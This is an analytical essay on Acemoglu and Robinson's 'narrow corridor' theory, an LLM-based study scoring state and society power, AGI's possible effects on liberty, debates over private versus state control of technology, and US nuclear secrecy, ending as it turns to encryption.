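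Well inside the corridor, the same gain in state power does no lasting damage. Society falls behind the state, but the contest is still close enough to be worth the effort, and society catches up. For a weak state, the gain makes liberty possible. The model therefore doesn't show whether public control makes citizens more or less free in general. It does imply that, of two countries with equally strong societies, the one whose state is already stronger is more likely to become despotic after the same gain.

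Acemoglu and Robinson use this result to qualify the sociologist Charles Tilly's line that "war made the state, and the state made war". War can push a country with a weak state into the corridor, but it can also push another country out. They also reject the view, which they attribute to the political scientists Samuel Huntington and Francis Fukuyama, that a country should build a strong state first and add democracy later. In their model, if the state gets too far ahead, both stop developing.

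The basic version of Acemoglu and Robinson's model assumes that each generation cares only about its own contest between state and society. Under that assumption, a country can end up with a despotic, weak or inclusive state. If the players are patient enough, every country eventually reaches the inclusive state. The three-way split is therefore not a general feature of such contests, though Acemoglu and Robinson think impatience is realistic because ruling families die out and wars destroy states.

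The equations also contain no measure of liberty. In the inclusive state, each side has an even chance of taking all of the economy's income, which hardly describes a free country. The model explains how a balance between the two sides can arise and last, but the claim that this balance produces freedom needs historical evidence.

### Switzerland, Prussia and Montenegro

Acemoglu and Robinson compare three places they consider similar in many ways around 1600. The Swiss cantons had assemblies and customarily took collective oaths. In 1291 three of them agreed to help one another and to accept no judge from outside their valleys, and in 1315 they defeated a Habsburg army at Morgarten. Repeated Habsburg threats pushed them into a larger confederation and towards some central authority.

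Brandenburg-Prussia also had representative bodies, the Estates, whose consent its ruler needed for taxes. In 1653 they granted Frederick William 530,000 thalers over six years and, more importantly, the right to collect the money himself. In exchange he exempted the nobles from tax. He then used his new officials to tax without consent, and he intimidated or arrested leading opponents. By 1659 the Estates dealt only with local matters. In this account, the Thirty Years War had pushed Prussia out of the corridor.

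In Montenegro, clans resisted every attempt to build a state. When Prince Danilo tried to raise taxes in 1853, several clans revolted, and a member of one of those clans assassinated him in 1860. Continuous war with the Ottomans gave the clans good reason to want a central state, but it never created one.

The theory predicts that Switzerland should have ended up with a more capable state than Prussia, and the authors test this with taxes. They estimate that in 1860 tax revenue was about 10% of national income in Switzerland and 5% in Prussia. The Swiss figure is shaky because the authors found no historical estimates for the cantons, which raised most of the money. They took federal revenue, which was only about 1.8% of national income, and scaled it up using the ratio of cantonal and municipal revenue to federal revenue in 1965 and 2018.

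The starting positions are uncertain too. Acemoglu and Robinson call it "plausible" that Prussia began in or near the corridor, but they have no measure of how strong its society was. A historian who knows the outcome can easily choose a starting point that fits it.

### Scoring countries with language models

One way around this problem is to measure state and society separately, decade by decade. *Mapping the Narrow Corridor with Large Language Models* (Songhori, 2026) does this for twelve countries using four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the open-weight Qwen 2.5 72B. For each decade, a model first listed the events and trends that affected the power of the state or society. It then scored the power of each from 0 to 10 against a fixed scale, with its earlier scores in view. This took about 1,600 model calls and cost roughly $15.

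The models placed most countries where the book does. The United Kingdom, France, the United States and India were in the corridor, China and Iran were above it with dominant states, and Somalia, Lebanon and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were low on state power. Chile left the corridor with the coup of 1973 and moved back towards it after 1990. The exception was Zambia, which Songhori had classed as a Paper Leviathan. The models put it inside the corridor by 2020, with scores of about 5.8 for society and 6.0 for the state, because of its multiparty democracy and peaceful transfers of power since 1991. Claude Opus 4.8 placed Colombia closer to the corridor than a Paper Leviathan should be.

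Iran's path resembles the model's edge case. Society's score peaked in the 1970s, when mass mobilisation brought down the Shah, and collapsed in the 1980s as the revolutionary state consolidated power.

Songhori compared Claude Opus 4.8's scores with those of V-Dem, a large project that combines ratings from many country experts, using rank correlations, where 1 means that two series rise and fall in the same order and 0 means no relation. Long-term trends inflate the agreement between levels, so changes from one period to the next are a better test. For changes in society's power, the correlation was 0.66 for China, 0.60 for Iran and 0.40 for France, but only 0.21 for the United Kingdom and 0.05 for India. For changes in state power, it was close to zero in most countries, including France (0.04) and the United Kingdom (0.07). V-Dem's measure of state power records authority over territory,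 which is already near its maximum in established states, so it cannot capture a government's growing ability to tax incomes or run schools.

Songhori does not treat agreement with V-Dem as proof that the models' scores are accurate, because V-Dem's figures were almost certainly in their training data. The four models' scores also agreed moderately well with one another, but the models may share the same biases, especially towards English-language and Western sources. Translating the prompts for five countries moved the scores by only 0.3 to 0.5 points on average, though the models often still reasoned in English. An early mistake can also carry forward, because each score builds on those before it. Songhori considers twelve countries too few for general conclusions.

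The agreement with the book deserves even more caution, because the models may partly have been recalling its verdicts. The scoring prompt names *The Narrow Corridor*, and Claude Opus 4.8's notes on Britain in the 1830s mention that Acemoglu and Robinson use the period as an example. The match is therefore weak evidence that the verdicts are right. Zambia is more informative because the models departed from the label Songhori had chosen.

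### Advanced AI and the corridor

A technology can move a country in either direction, depending on who gets to use it. In *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025) apply this idea to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs a wide range of mental tasks as well as the top tenth of skilled adults. They see the corridor as a fragile equilibrium that depends partly on technology, and think AGI could push countries out of it on either side.

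The push towards despotism comes from easier surveillance and enforcement. Governments can regulate only what they can observe, and AI that watches every camera feed in real time would let them punish infractions that officials now miss or ignore. Bullock and colleagues give the example of Tesla's 2022 recall of its self-driving software, which let cars roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. Human drivers often do the same, and police officers use their discretion. Software makes every instance visible, which leads to strict compliance.

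AI could also replace officials, and a single automated system could give a few people control over decisions now spread across thousands. Bullock and colleagues think this centralisation may be the most important of the dangers that carry over from today's AI to AGI. They consider it incompatible with a free society unless governments build in ways for others to share control. They add that automation could also treat people better, since a capable system could take account of circumstances that today's crude software misses. As an example of the current problem, they cite the automated audits of low-income American taxpayers, which fall disproportionately on Black single mothers.

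The spread of AI outside government could weaken the state. People could use it to create false identities and financial structures too complicated for officials to follow, and billions of AI agents acting for their users could overwhelm the agencies that supervise them. Criminals or insurgents could use it to manipulate elections. If private groups adopt AGI faster than governments do, public authority may wither. Electronic payments have both strengthened and weakened states on a smaller scale. They made ordinary spending much easier for governments to trace, while Bitcoin opened new routes for laundering money.

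In the model, one push raises *s* faster than *x* and the other does the reverse, though an AI-equipped criminal gang does not fit well as an example of a capable society. Bullock and colleagues describe possibilities more than they make forecasts, and they do not estimate which push is stronger. To limit both dangers, they recommend privacy technology, human oversight of automated agencies and new ways for citizens to take part in decisions. These measures can conflict. Strong encryption protects dissidents but also hides crimes, so Bullock and colleagues suggest legal procedures for overriding privacy protections in defined cases, which would return some power to the state.

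The model may also understate the push towards despotism. In it, the economy's income is the same however the contest turns out. But real rulers have needed citizens to produce that income, and AI could reduce that need.

### Objections to the corridor

A reviewer for the Independent Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects that Acemoglu and Robinson equate statelessness with lawlessness and ignore research on communities that govern themselves well. On this view, stateless communities should be compared with the states they could realistically have had, which were seldom ideal Shackled Leviathans. The "cage of norms" partly answers the objection, because Acemoglu and Robinson accept that stateless societies can keep order and criticise them for the restrictions they impose. The theory does not settle whether a Montenegrin clan member would have been freer under Prussian rule.

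A review in a Cato Institute magazine objects that if society must always run to keep up with the state, the state must always keep growing. In the formal model, the state's capacity stops growing at 1, but only because 1 is the assumed maximum. A better reply is that a state can gain capacity without becoming larger or more intrusive. For example, a tax office that makes fewer mistakes has more capacity without reducing anyone's freedom.

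Vigilance can also turn into distrust that weakens the state. Liberal Currents' *A Fraught and Narrow Corridor for Liberty* describes a vicious cycle in which citizens who distrust the state give it less money and authority, so it performs badly and confirms their distrust. In the model, by contrast, society's strength spurs the elite to build more state capacity, and citizens cannot withhold funds from the state. The surcharge below the threshold produces a similar downward spiral once a state is weak, but it does not explain why a capable state would begin to decline.

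Political scientists who favour building the state first can point to South Korea, which industrialised under authoritarian governments and became a democracy after mass protests in 1987. Acemoglu and Robinson could answer that by then Korean students and workers had organised well enough to bring the country into the corridor. That may be true, but if a crackdown had succeeded, they could have said that society was still too weak. Testing the theory therefore requires measures of society's strength that do not depend on the outcome. Acemoglu and Robinson do make testable predictions, such as that escaping despotism becomes harder the longer it lasts, and Acemoglu expects China's transition to be very difficult after some 2,500 years of state dominance.

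The economist Avinash Dixit makes a more basic objection in *Somewhere in the Middle You Can Survive* (2021). He praises the book's scope but argues that "state" and "society" each need unpacking, because much of what matters happens within and across them. The book's own account of Prussia supports this. Frederick William divided the Estates by exempting the nobles from tax, and a model that treats society as a single player cannot represent that bargain. Acemoglu and Robinson use single players to show that the contest between state and society can by itself produce three kinds of state, without large differences in geography or culture. That is a good reason for a simple model, but the simplicity makes it a poor guide to conflicts in which part of society sides with the state.

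Large technology companies belong with society when they resist a government's demands and with the elite when they work for it. The authors define society's capacity as people's ability to organise and pursue common goals, so a company's wealth counts towards it only if citizens can use that wealth. Nationalising such a company would add to the state's capacity but might take very little away from society's.

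## Are citizens freer when companies hold the technology?

Very few people own a power station or a data centre, so most use the technology on somebody else's terms, whether a company or a government owns it. Defenders of private ownership therefore need to show that companies have less power over people than a government would, or that people can escape a company's power more easily than a government's.

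### Hale on ordinary property

In *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State*, Robert Hale (1923) argued that property rights depend on government coercion. He thought many economists of his time had overlooked this when they claimed that people in a market economy were free from coercion unless the government intervened. For example, the owner of a bag of peanuts can call on the government to stop anyone else from eating them, however peacefully. The owner can also lift that ban at will, and a customer pays five cents to have it lifted. G. A. Cohen made a similar point decades later with his example of the unpaid-for jacket.

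This hardly matters with peanuts, but Hale applied the same reasoning to work. People with no money need an owner's permission to eat any food, farm any land or use any machine, and owners usually give it only to people who work for them. Hale concluded that property law coerces people into working for factory owners. He added that workers can coerce in return by withholding their labour, as customers can by withholding their money. Hale used "coercion" as a neutral term. In his sense, both the tax on tobacco and the manufacturer's price are compulsory payments, and either may be justified.

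Hale reached a conclusion about public ownership similar to Steiner's law. If officials took control of a factory from its owner, he wrote, this would "merely transfer the constraining power to a different set of persons". People might end up more or less able in practice to do what they want, but the total amount of constraint would stay the same.

Matt Zwolinski's *Are markets coercive?* (2026) objects that this reasoning makes the definition of coercion too broad. On Hale's definition, a person who refuses to give up a kidney is coercing the patient who needs it, because the refusal relies on the law to exclude the patient. And if every system contains the same amount of coercion, the concept cannot be used to distinguish Sweden from North Korea. Zwolinski keeps Hale's observation that property restricts people's options but weighs each restriction by how important the lost options are,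 what alternatives remain, and how directly one person controls another. Hale did not claim to rank societies, so the objection counts mainly against people who use his essay to condemn markets. But it shows the limit of his argument, which establishes that owners have the same kind of power as officials but not how much of it they have.

### Anderson's private governments

In her lectures *Liberty, Equality, and Private Government* (2015), the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson describes the typical American workplace as a government that gives almost everyone a superior whom they must obey. Superiors can change their orders without notice, read their inferiors' email and punish them for their politics. Inferiors cannot vote their superiors out and can seldom take them to court. The government owns all the equipment and plans all production. It cannot imprison anyone, and its usual punishment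 is exile, which means being fired. The lectures became her book *Private Government* (2017).

In *My Tanner lecture comment on Elizabeth Anderson* (2015), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen suggested that Anderson's phrase "communist dictators" might be deliberate hyperbole. Her definition of private government is more careful. A government is private with respect to the people under it if it can give them orders, punish disobedience and treat its decisions as none of their business. This does not depend on who owns it. States became public in this sense only after centuries of struggle, and authoritarian rulers still treat the affairs of state as their private business. So nationalizing a technology does not make it public in Anderson's sense unless citizens can find out what its managers are doing and hold them to account.

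Anderson blames industrial technology for the power of employers. Seventeenth-century radicals such as the Levellers, and later Adam Smith and Thomas Paine, hoped that free markets would let most people work for themselves. But few workers could afford a steam-powered cotton mill. Some New England factories tried renting floor space and machines to independent contractors, but the contractors hoarded information and wore out the equipment, and firms run by managers replaced this arrangement.

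Anderson accepts that managers need broad authority at work, because no contract can foresee every task, but efficiency doesn't explain why that authority extends to life outside work. In the early twentieth century, Ford sent inspectors to workers' homes and paid its five-dollar daily wage only to those who kept clean houses, didn't drink and took in no lodgers. By her account, only about half of American workers have even partial legal protection for what they say off duty.

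The standard reply is that workers can leave, but *Private Government* treats this as a realistic choice for only a small minority, according to the abstract of *Talking About Private Government*, a review of economists' replies to the book. Most people who quit must find another employer with similar powers. Competition between employers limits what any one of them can demand of workers, but it protects workers much less from conditions that nearly all employers impose.

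Anderson also argues that the state can increase citizens' freedom by limiting the power of private governments over them. A law that forbids employers to fire people for being gay restricts employers, but it leaves many more workers free to live openly. She rejects the zero-sum view of Ken Cuccinelli, a former attorney general of Virginia, who describes liberty as a pie divided between the government and its citizens.

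### Hayek on the most powerful monopolist

The economist Friedrich Hayek made the best-known case against transferring companies' power to the state. *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) concedes that a private monopolist has people at its mercy, but in a competitive market, a customer refused by one seller can go to another. An authority in charge of the whole economy would be "the most powerful monopolist conceivable". Hayek feared that, rather than exploit people for profit, it would decide what they could have according to whether it approved of their aims, and that it could discriminate between individuals as it liked.

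Hayek took the opposite view from Hale. He argued that nationalization not only transfers power from owners to the state but also creates a power that nobody has in a competitive society. As long as many owners act independently, none of them can decide another person's fate. Hayek thought that a millionaire employer had much less power over him than the most minor official whose permission he needed to live or work. He also thought that a penniless member of a minority would be freer if other members owned property and could offer work than if he nominally owned a share in everything.

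Hayek was writing about a government that directs all production. A state electricity network in an otherwise private economy is much less dangerous, since its customers can still choose their jobs, shops and newspapers. But Hayek thought that control of one crucial resource could spread to other parts of life. For example, once officials decide who may buy foreign currency, they also decide who may travel abroad or order foreign books. By the same reasoning, control of a technology is riskier the more other activities depend on it, whether a government or a single company controls it.

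In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Hayek is less worried about private power. He cites Henry Ford and the US Atomic Energy Commission as having great power but no power to coerce particular people for purposes they choose. Ford's home inspections make him a surprising example. Hayek would answer that an employer who can only stop paying people does not coerce them, even if they cannot earn as much elsewhere. He allowed exceptions for periods of severe unemployment and for mining towns, but considered them rare in a prosperous, competitive society. He and Anderson therefore disagree partly over a factual question, how hard it is for ordinary workers to leave.

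Hayek's clearest example of private coercion is the owner of the only spring in an oasis, who can make the settlers do anything in exchange for water. Hayek's remedy is to require the owner to treat all customers alike. Ronald Hamowy, in his 1961 critique *Hayek's Concept of Freedom*, asks at what price the sale becomes coercive, and whether an owner who demanded only the settlers' friendship would be coercing them. He also imagines an owner who thinks the water sacred and will not sell it at any price. The settlers would die of thirst, but nobody would have coerced them by Hayek's definition, because the owner is not trying to make them do anything. Equal treatment would not save them, since the owner refuses everyone, so they need a rule that obliges the owner to supply them.

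### Rahman's public utilities

In his book *Democracy Against Domination* (2017) and his article "The New Utilities" (2018), the legal scholar K. Sabeel Rahman revives an idea from American reformers of the early twentieth century, who held that a company in control of a necessity has power over the public that competition might not curb. They responded with public utility regulation, which leaves the company in private hands but requires it to serve everyone at fair prices and without discrimination. Rahman also proposes separating the essential service from the company's other businesses and creating public options where private firms face little competition.

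Hayek's rule of equal treatment is one part of this programme. Hayek and Rahman differ mostly over how often the rule is needed. Hayek thought monopolies over essential goods were exceptional, while Rahman sees the same problem in modern infrastructure such as broadband and internet platforms. On Pettit's view, regulation of this kind can reduce domination without nationalization, because the company loses its power to refuse people at will.

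But regulation gives power to regulators, who may use it badly. Thomas Nixon Carver, the economist Hale was criticising, supported control of monopoly prices only as the lesser evil. He expected controlled prices to serve "the trusts and the politicians" instead of the trusts alone. Companies can also lobby for rules that keep out competitors. Rahman's proposal therefore depends on regulators who answer to the people the company serves.

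### An editor loses her electricity

Suppose a local newspaper editor has paid her bills, but her electricity supplier cuts her off because it disliked one of her stories. Her options depend on who the supplier is.

| Supplier | Exit | Appeal | Vote | Legal protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One company of five | Switch to one of the other four | The company's complaints office | None in the company, and little need for one | Her contract and consumer law |
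| Sole private company | A generator, or moving away | A regulator, if there is one | Only for the politicians who oversee the regulator | Any legal duty to supply her |
| State monopoly | A generator, or moving away | Officials, then the courts | For the government that runs the network | Statutes and constitutional rights, if courts enforce them |

If the supplier is one of five, she can switch to another without winning an appeal or an election. If the paperwork and two lost days of work cost her $500, the company can threaten her with a loss of only $500, so it cannot make her drop a story she values more than that. If the supplier is the only one, the same threat means she could lose the newspaper, which may be worth $50,000 to her.

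On these numbers, Hale and Hayek are each partly right. If the government buys all five companies and merges them, the cost of defying the supplier rises from $500 to $50,000, which gives the government more power over her than anyone held before, as Hayek argued. If the government buys a sole supplier, she already faced a loss of $50,000, and the power to disconnect her has changed hands, as Hale argued. Even then, Hayek has a point, because the new owner also commands the police and the tax inspectors. A company that wanted to do more than disconnect her would usually have to break the law or persuade officials to help.

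The protection from competition depends on the companies deciding independently. If each of the other four would turn her away one time in ten, for its own unrelated reasons, all four would do so only one time in 10,000. If all four consult the same blacklist, one entry on it shuts her out. The five companies may also sell electricity over one set of wires. The owner of the wires is then the only supplier of something she needs, however many companies sell electricity.

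A state monopoly can give citizens a better way to appeal its decisions than a private one. In *Jackson v. Metropolitan Edison* (1974), a Pennsylvania woman argued that her private electricity company had violated the Constitution by cutting her off without adequate notice or a hearing. The US Supreme Court ruled that the constitutional right to due process did not apply because the company, though heavily regulated, was not an arm of the state. In *Memphis Light, Gas and Water Division v. Craft* (1978), a city-owned utility had billed a family twice because their house had two sets of meters, and had cut them off repeatedly. The Court held that the utility had to tell customers how to dispute a bill before disconnecting them.

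The Memphis family had stronger constitutional protection than the Pennsylvania woman because a government owned their supplier, so state ownership does not always leave customers more exposed. But their right rested partly on a Tennessee rule that utilities could disconnect people only for good cause, and it protected them because judges were willing to rule against a city. Where a minister can dismiss judges, the editor's right of appeal against a state monopoly offers almost no protection.

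Elections protect the public as a whole better than they protect a person whom the government dislikes. Voters have a good reason to remove a government if the state electricity network raises everyone's prices or has a nationwide blackout. But if the network disconnects one newspaper editor, everyone else's lights stay on, and many people may never learn why her newspaper stopped appearing.

General rules do not fully protect this editor. Hamowy also objected to Hayek that a government can oppress people with laws that apply equally to all, citing conscription. A statute that cut off power to every unlicensed newspaper would treat all editors alike, and this editor would still lose hers. She also needs specific rights, such as a right to publish, that a majority cannot easily remove.

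Being able to switch companies protects a citizen only where competition is real, and voting protects her only where courts, a free press and secure rights constrain the government. A private monopoly with no regulator is worse for her than a state monopoly under independent courts. A state monopoly without such courts is worse still, because she cannot switch to another provider and the government also controls the police.

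### Platforms and AI companies

Recent work extends Pettit's idea of domination to companies whose services run on algorithms. Hamilton's *Digital Domination* (2025) argues that digital advertising and social media companies can interfere in their users' choices at will and with impunity. When researchers working with Facebook made users' news feeds more positive or more negative, the users' own posts shifted in the same direction. Users could not hold anyone at the company to account for changing their feeds.

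Companies also have power over politics. When Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would stand for mayor, OpenAI blocked his access. Hamilton accepts that the ban may have been reasonable, but points out that it let a company remove a potential candidate from an election. Elon Musk's platform X agreed to the Turkish government's demands to censor some posts before an important election. Private ownership protects people from a government only if the company is able and willing to refuse its demands.

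Hamilton answers the objection that people can close their accounts by arguing that avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up basic services, such as email and shared documents, that many people need for work. People who leave a platform also still live under politicians its users helped elect. Leaving works much better for the editor with five electricity suppliers, because the company she leaves no longer affects her.

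Other writers think algorithms might prevent domination. Hamilton discusses "Rule by Automation" (2022), in which Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram argue that software has no will of its own and leaves less room for officials' discretion and moods. A program that disconnected customers only for unpaid bills would not cut off an editor because an official held a grudge. Sparks and Jayaram accept that this helps only if citizens have equal influence over the system and can contest its decisions, since otherwise its designers keep their power. In *The Digital Republic* (2022), Jamie Susskind wants algorithms to meet moral standards that communities choose democratically. Hamilton answers that a majority can dominate a minority through its moral standards, and the editor faces the same problem with elections.

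The most serious objection to this approach is that it counts too much as domination. If power makes people unfree even when nobody uses it, the owners of newspapers and television channels also dominate their audiences. Hamilton agrees that they may. But a test that nearly every large media company fails does little to show which of them most need control. Zwolinski made much the same complaint about Hale.

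Hamilton acknowledges research that dispels some fears about social media's influence, but argues that the power to influence people is enough to compromise their freedom. Critics such as Carter and Kramer judge unfreedom partly by how likely interference is, so they would take the same research as a sign that users are freer than Hamilton thinks.

One of Hamilton's examples also stretches the idea of domination. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements will not spoil the surprise for his partner. Hamilton calls this domination, yet he follows Pettit in excluding accidental interference, such as unknowingly taking another passenger's favourite seat on a train. An advertising system that reveals a secret by accident looks more like accidental interference than domination. OpenAI's decision to block Miller fits Pettit's idea better because it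 was deliberate and aimed at a particular person.

The objection is much weaker if domination comes in degrees, and Zwolinski's three considerations are a reasonable way to measure it. A company that recommends videos has some power over its viewers, but one that can shut people out of their email and documents has more, because they depend on those services and cannot easily replace them. By this measure, OpenAI had limited power over Miller as long as rival companies sold comparable chatbots and did not follow its ban. If hospitals, newspapers and law firms all came to depend on one company's AI system, that company would be like the sole electricity supplier, and Rahman's duty to serve everyone would fit it well. If a government then took over the company, a customer it cut off would need a court willing to rule against the owner, as the Memphis family had.

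## What did government control of nuclear energy, cryptography and electricity do to liberty?

Two months after the atomic bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, George Orwell argued in *You and the Atom Bomb* that despotism usually follows when the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make, but that "the common people have a chance" when it is cheap and simple. He classed tanks, battleships and bombers as tyrannical weapons, and longbows, muskets, rifles and hand grenades as democratic ones. Only three or four countries could afford to make an atomic bomb, so he expected it to strengthen governments against individuals and leave two or three super-states in charge of the world.

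Orwell thought that an atomic bomb as cheap and easy to make as a bicycle might have ended the centralised police state, but might also have "plunged us back into barbarism". His test measures how a weapon changes the balance of power between rulers and ruled, but leaves out what people might do to one another with it.

The economic historians' version of the test supports him, though their explanation differs. Hariri and Wingender (2023), in *Jumping the Gun*, tracked the spread of 29 repressive military technologies between 1820 and 2010. In a summary, *The Perils of Modern Arms*, they report that among autocracies with similar incomes, those with better arms than the median were only half as likely to become democracies. Popular resistance made democracy more likely only where a country's weapons were not ahead of its economy. They explain these results by how much modern arms destroy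 per dollar and per soldier, rather than by the higher cost of each weapon. Because modern arms destroy far more on both measures, a ruler needs fewer taxpayers and conscripts. Muskets worked best in large armies, and European rulers had to grant rights to the people who served in those armies and paid for them.

Stanley (2025) extends Orwell's idea beyond weapons in *Many Are Focused on the Wrong Questions When it Comes to AI*, an essay for the American Civil Liberties Union. The photocopier helped Soviet dissidents spread banned texts, while a television station is easy for a despot to control. Laws and design can weaken a technology's tendency to help either dissidents or despots. Independent management and free-speech rights help protect broadcasting from such control, and a manufacturer can build a copier that marks each page so police can trace it. Governments have made very different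 choices of this kind about nuclear energy, encryption and electricity.

### The atomic monopoly

The *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* created the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), a civilian body of five members, and made it the owner of all fissionable material in the United States, chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium. The AEC also owned every plant that could make enough of this material for a bomb. Previous owners received compensation. The AEC could lend material to researchers and doctors, but never enough for a weapon. Nobody could patent an invention useful only for nuclear weapons or for producing fissionable material, and anyone who made such an invention had to report it.

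Congress controlled information just as strictly. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or generating power from it, unless the AEC decided that publication would do no harm. Anyone who disclosed such data in order to injure the United States could face the death penalty if a jury recommended it. The definition covered private scientists' discoveries as well as government files, so officials could treat nuclear information as "born secret", as the historian Alex Wellerstein points out, according to Physics World. The government last classified privately produced information on this basis in 2001, according to Secrecy News' *Nuclear Secrecy* (2021).

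The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) had to investigate the "character, associations, and loyalty" of anyone who wanted access to restricted data, including private contractors' employees. In 1954 the AEC withdrew the clearance of J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first bombs, after a hearing about his left-wing friends and his opposition to a rushed hydrogen bomb programme. The Department of Energy annulled the decision in 2022, 55 years after his death. Physicists who needed a clearance to work in their own field had good reason to choose their friends carefully even if the FBI never questioned them, which is domination in Pettit's sense.

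The safety citizens gained in return is hard to measure, because it consists of disasters that did not happen. No private group has built a nuclear weapon. President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, and nine have it now. American law is only part of the reason, since making fissionable material takes huge plants, and treaties and inspections have restrained many governments. The secrecy rules did not stop the Soviet Union from testing a bomb in 1949, or Britain, which the 1946 Act cut off from American research, from testing one in 1952. State ownership of fissionable material probably did more for safety than secrecy did.

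Secrecy also protected officials from the public. Between 1945 and 1947, doctors working for the bomb programme injected 18 patients with plutonium and told almost none of them what it was. In April 1947 an AEC official instructed staff not to release documents on human experiments that might upset public opinion or lead to lawsuits. The government began to open these files only after 1993, under Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary. She also published a complete list of American nuclear tests and the size of the country's stocks of plutonium and enriched uranium. Steven Aftergood, the author of Secrecy News, considers this the biggest departure from nuclear secrecy since 1945, but accepts that her successors were more like her predecessors. He concludes that reform depends on who is in charge. If so, citizens could learn what their government had done only when an official was willing to tell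 them.

### Private reactors under a divided regulator

Congress ended the monopoly in 1954, mostly because of international rivalry. In *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009*, Walker and Wellock (2010) describe officials' fear that Britain or, worse, the Soviet Union would develop civilian nuclear power first. A new Atomic Energy Act let companies build and run reactors under licence and opened up much of the technical data. The government still owned the fuel for another ten years.

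This loosening gave companies more freedom, but it did less for the people who lived near their reactors. The AEC now had to build weapons, promote nuclear power and protect the public from it, duties that Walker and Wellock judge incompatible within one agency. Commissioner Willard Libby worried in 1955 that "unnecessary regulation" would kill the industry before it got started. In 1956 the AEC let a group of companies led by Detroit Edison start building an experimental reactor beside Lake Erie, despite reservations from its own panel of safety experts. Part of that reactor's fuel melted in 1966, without serious harm to the public. Congress abolished the AEC in 1974 and gave safety regulation to a separate agency, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

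### The hydrogen bomb article

In 1979 the government, relying on the secrecy rules, asked a federal court in Wisconsin to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Howard Morland, a freelance writer, maintained that he had written it using only unclassified sources. The government's theory required no evidence that anyone had leaked the information or that officials had ever classified it, as the lawyer James Goodale noted in *'Born Classified'* (1979). Government lawyers also argued that public facts could become secret once somebody put them together.

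In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Judge Robert Warren granted the injunction, though he knew of no earlier case in which an American court had restrained a publication in this way. He accepted that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in a basement, but thought the article could help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He based his decision on a "disparity of risk": wrongly stopping the magazine would damage press freedom, which later judges and voters could repair, while wrongly allowing publication might contribute to a thermonuclear war, which nobody could undo.

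Warren's argument works only if the ban makes the catastrophe less likely. If a nuclear war would be ten million times worse than suppressing one article, suppression is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of war by more than one in ten million. A judge can almost never rule out a reduction that small, so the same reasoning could justify suppressing a great deal of physics. But even if the total risk is large, the ban removes hardly any of it if other countries can work out the same facts or other people publish them, and it still damages the press.

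While Warren's injunction kept *The Progressive* from printing its H-bomb article, other people published the same secrets. Physicists at Argonne National Laboratory wrote to a senator, listing public sources that gave the secret away. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but seven newspapers printed it anyway, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. When the magazine asked Warren to lift the injunction, his answer was secret, and the editors could not get permission to read it. In September a Wisconsin newspaper printed another letter containing the secret, and the government gave up its case a day later. The magazine's editor put its legal costs at $150,000, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Government Gives Up Efforts To Suppress H-Bomb Articles*. *The Progressive* published its article in November.

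Five countries had hydrogen bombs in 1979. Since then India has announced a thermonuclear test, which many experts doubt was a success, and North Korea probably carried out one in 2017. So publication did not lead to a rush of new hydrogen bombs, though it may have helped someone a little. Whether "born secret" is constitutional remains an open question, because the government dropped the case before an appeals court could rule.

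### Who may use the bomb

The Atomic Energy Act also affected the balance of power within the government. According to The President and the Bomb's *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, President Truman's administration left nearly all the bombs with the civilian AEC because it feared the armed forces might use them too soon. The military took custody under Eisenhower and later presidents, but still needed the president's authority to use the bombs. This arrangement restrains generals, but a president can still order a launch without asking Congress or a court.

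The political scientist Robert Dahl argued in *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (1985) that Americans had handed the most important decisions of their lives to a small group of guardians, like those Plato wanted to rule his ideal city. Experts know more about missiles than other citizens do, but Dahl saw no reason to trust them more than anybody else on moral questions, such as how many lives are worth risking and for what. In a later book he proposed that about a thousand citizens, chosen by lot, should study a major issue for perhaps a year and report their conclusions.

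In *Bomb Power* (2010), the historian Garry Wills blamed the bomb for a wider change in American government. The project that built it spent about $2 billion while most members of Congress knew nothing of it, and Wills thought later presidents had copied its secrecy for other purposes. He also argued that because a president must always be ready to launch nuclear weapons, Americans came to treat the commander-in-chief of the armed forces as the commander of civilians too. The literary scholar Elaine Scarry went further in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argued that a conventional war requires the consent of many people, since Congress must declare it and soldiers must agree to fight, while a nuclear war requires the consent of very few. She therefore considers nuclear weapons incompatible with democracy and wants governments to dismantle them. She makes a similar argument to Hariri and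 Wingender's about tanks and aircraft.

Wills's critics reply that presidents took extraordinary powers long before the bomb. Lincoln suspended the right to challenge detention in court, and Roosevelt's order of 1942 led to the internment of some 120,000 people of Japanese descent. The critics are right that the bomb does not explain every expansion of presidential power, but those wartime powers were temporary, while the power to launch nuclear weapons is permanent. Defenders of presidential control answer Scarry that elected members of Congress have funded the arsenal for eighty years, and that a president who had to wait for a vote while missiles were in the air could not deter an attack. The second point justifies quick retaliation, but not letting a president start a nuclear war alone. In 2016, two Democratic members of Congress introduced a bill that would have required a declaration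 of war before any first use of nuclear weapons, but it did not pass.

### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Governments dominated the field until 1976, when Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key over an open line. After that, anyone with a computer and some knowledge of mathematics could have strong encryption. By Orwell's test, encryption resembles a musket, because it costs almost nothing to copy and gives ordinary people a defence that even a rich government struggles to overcome.

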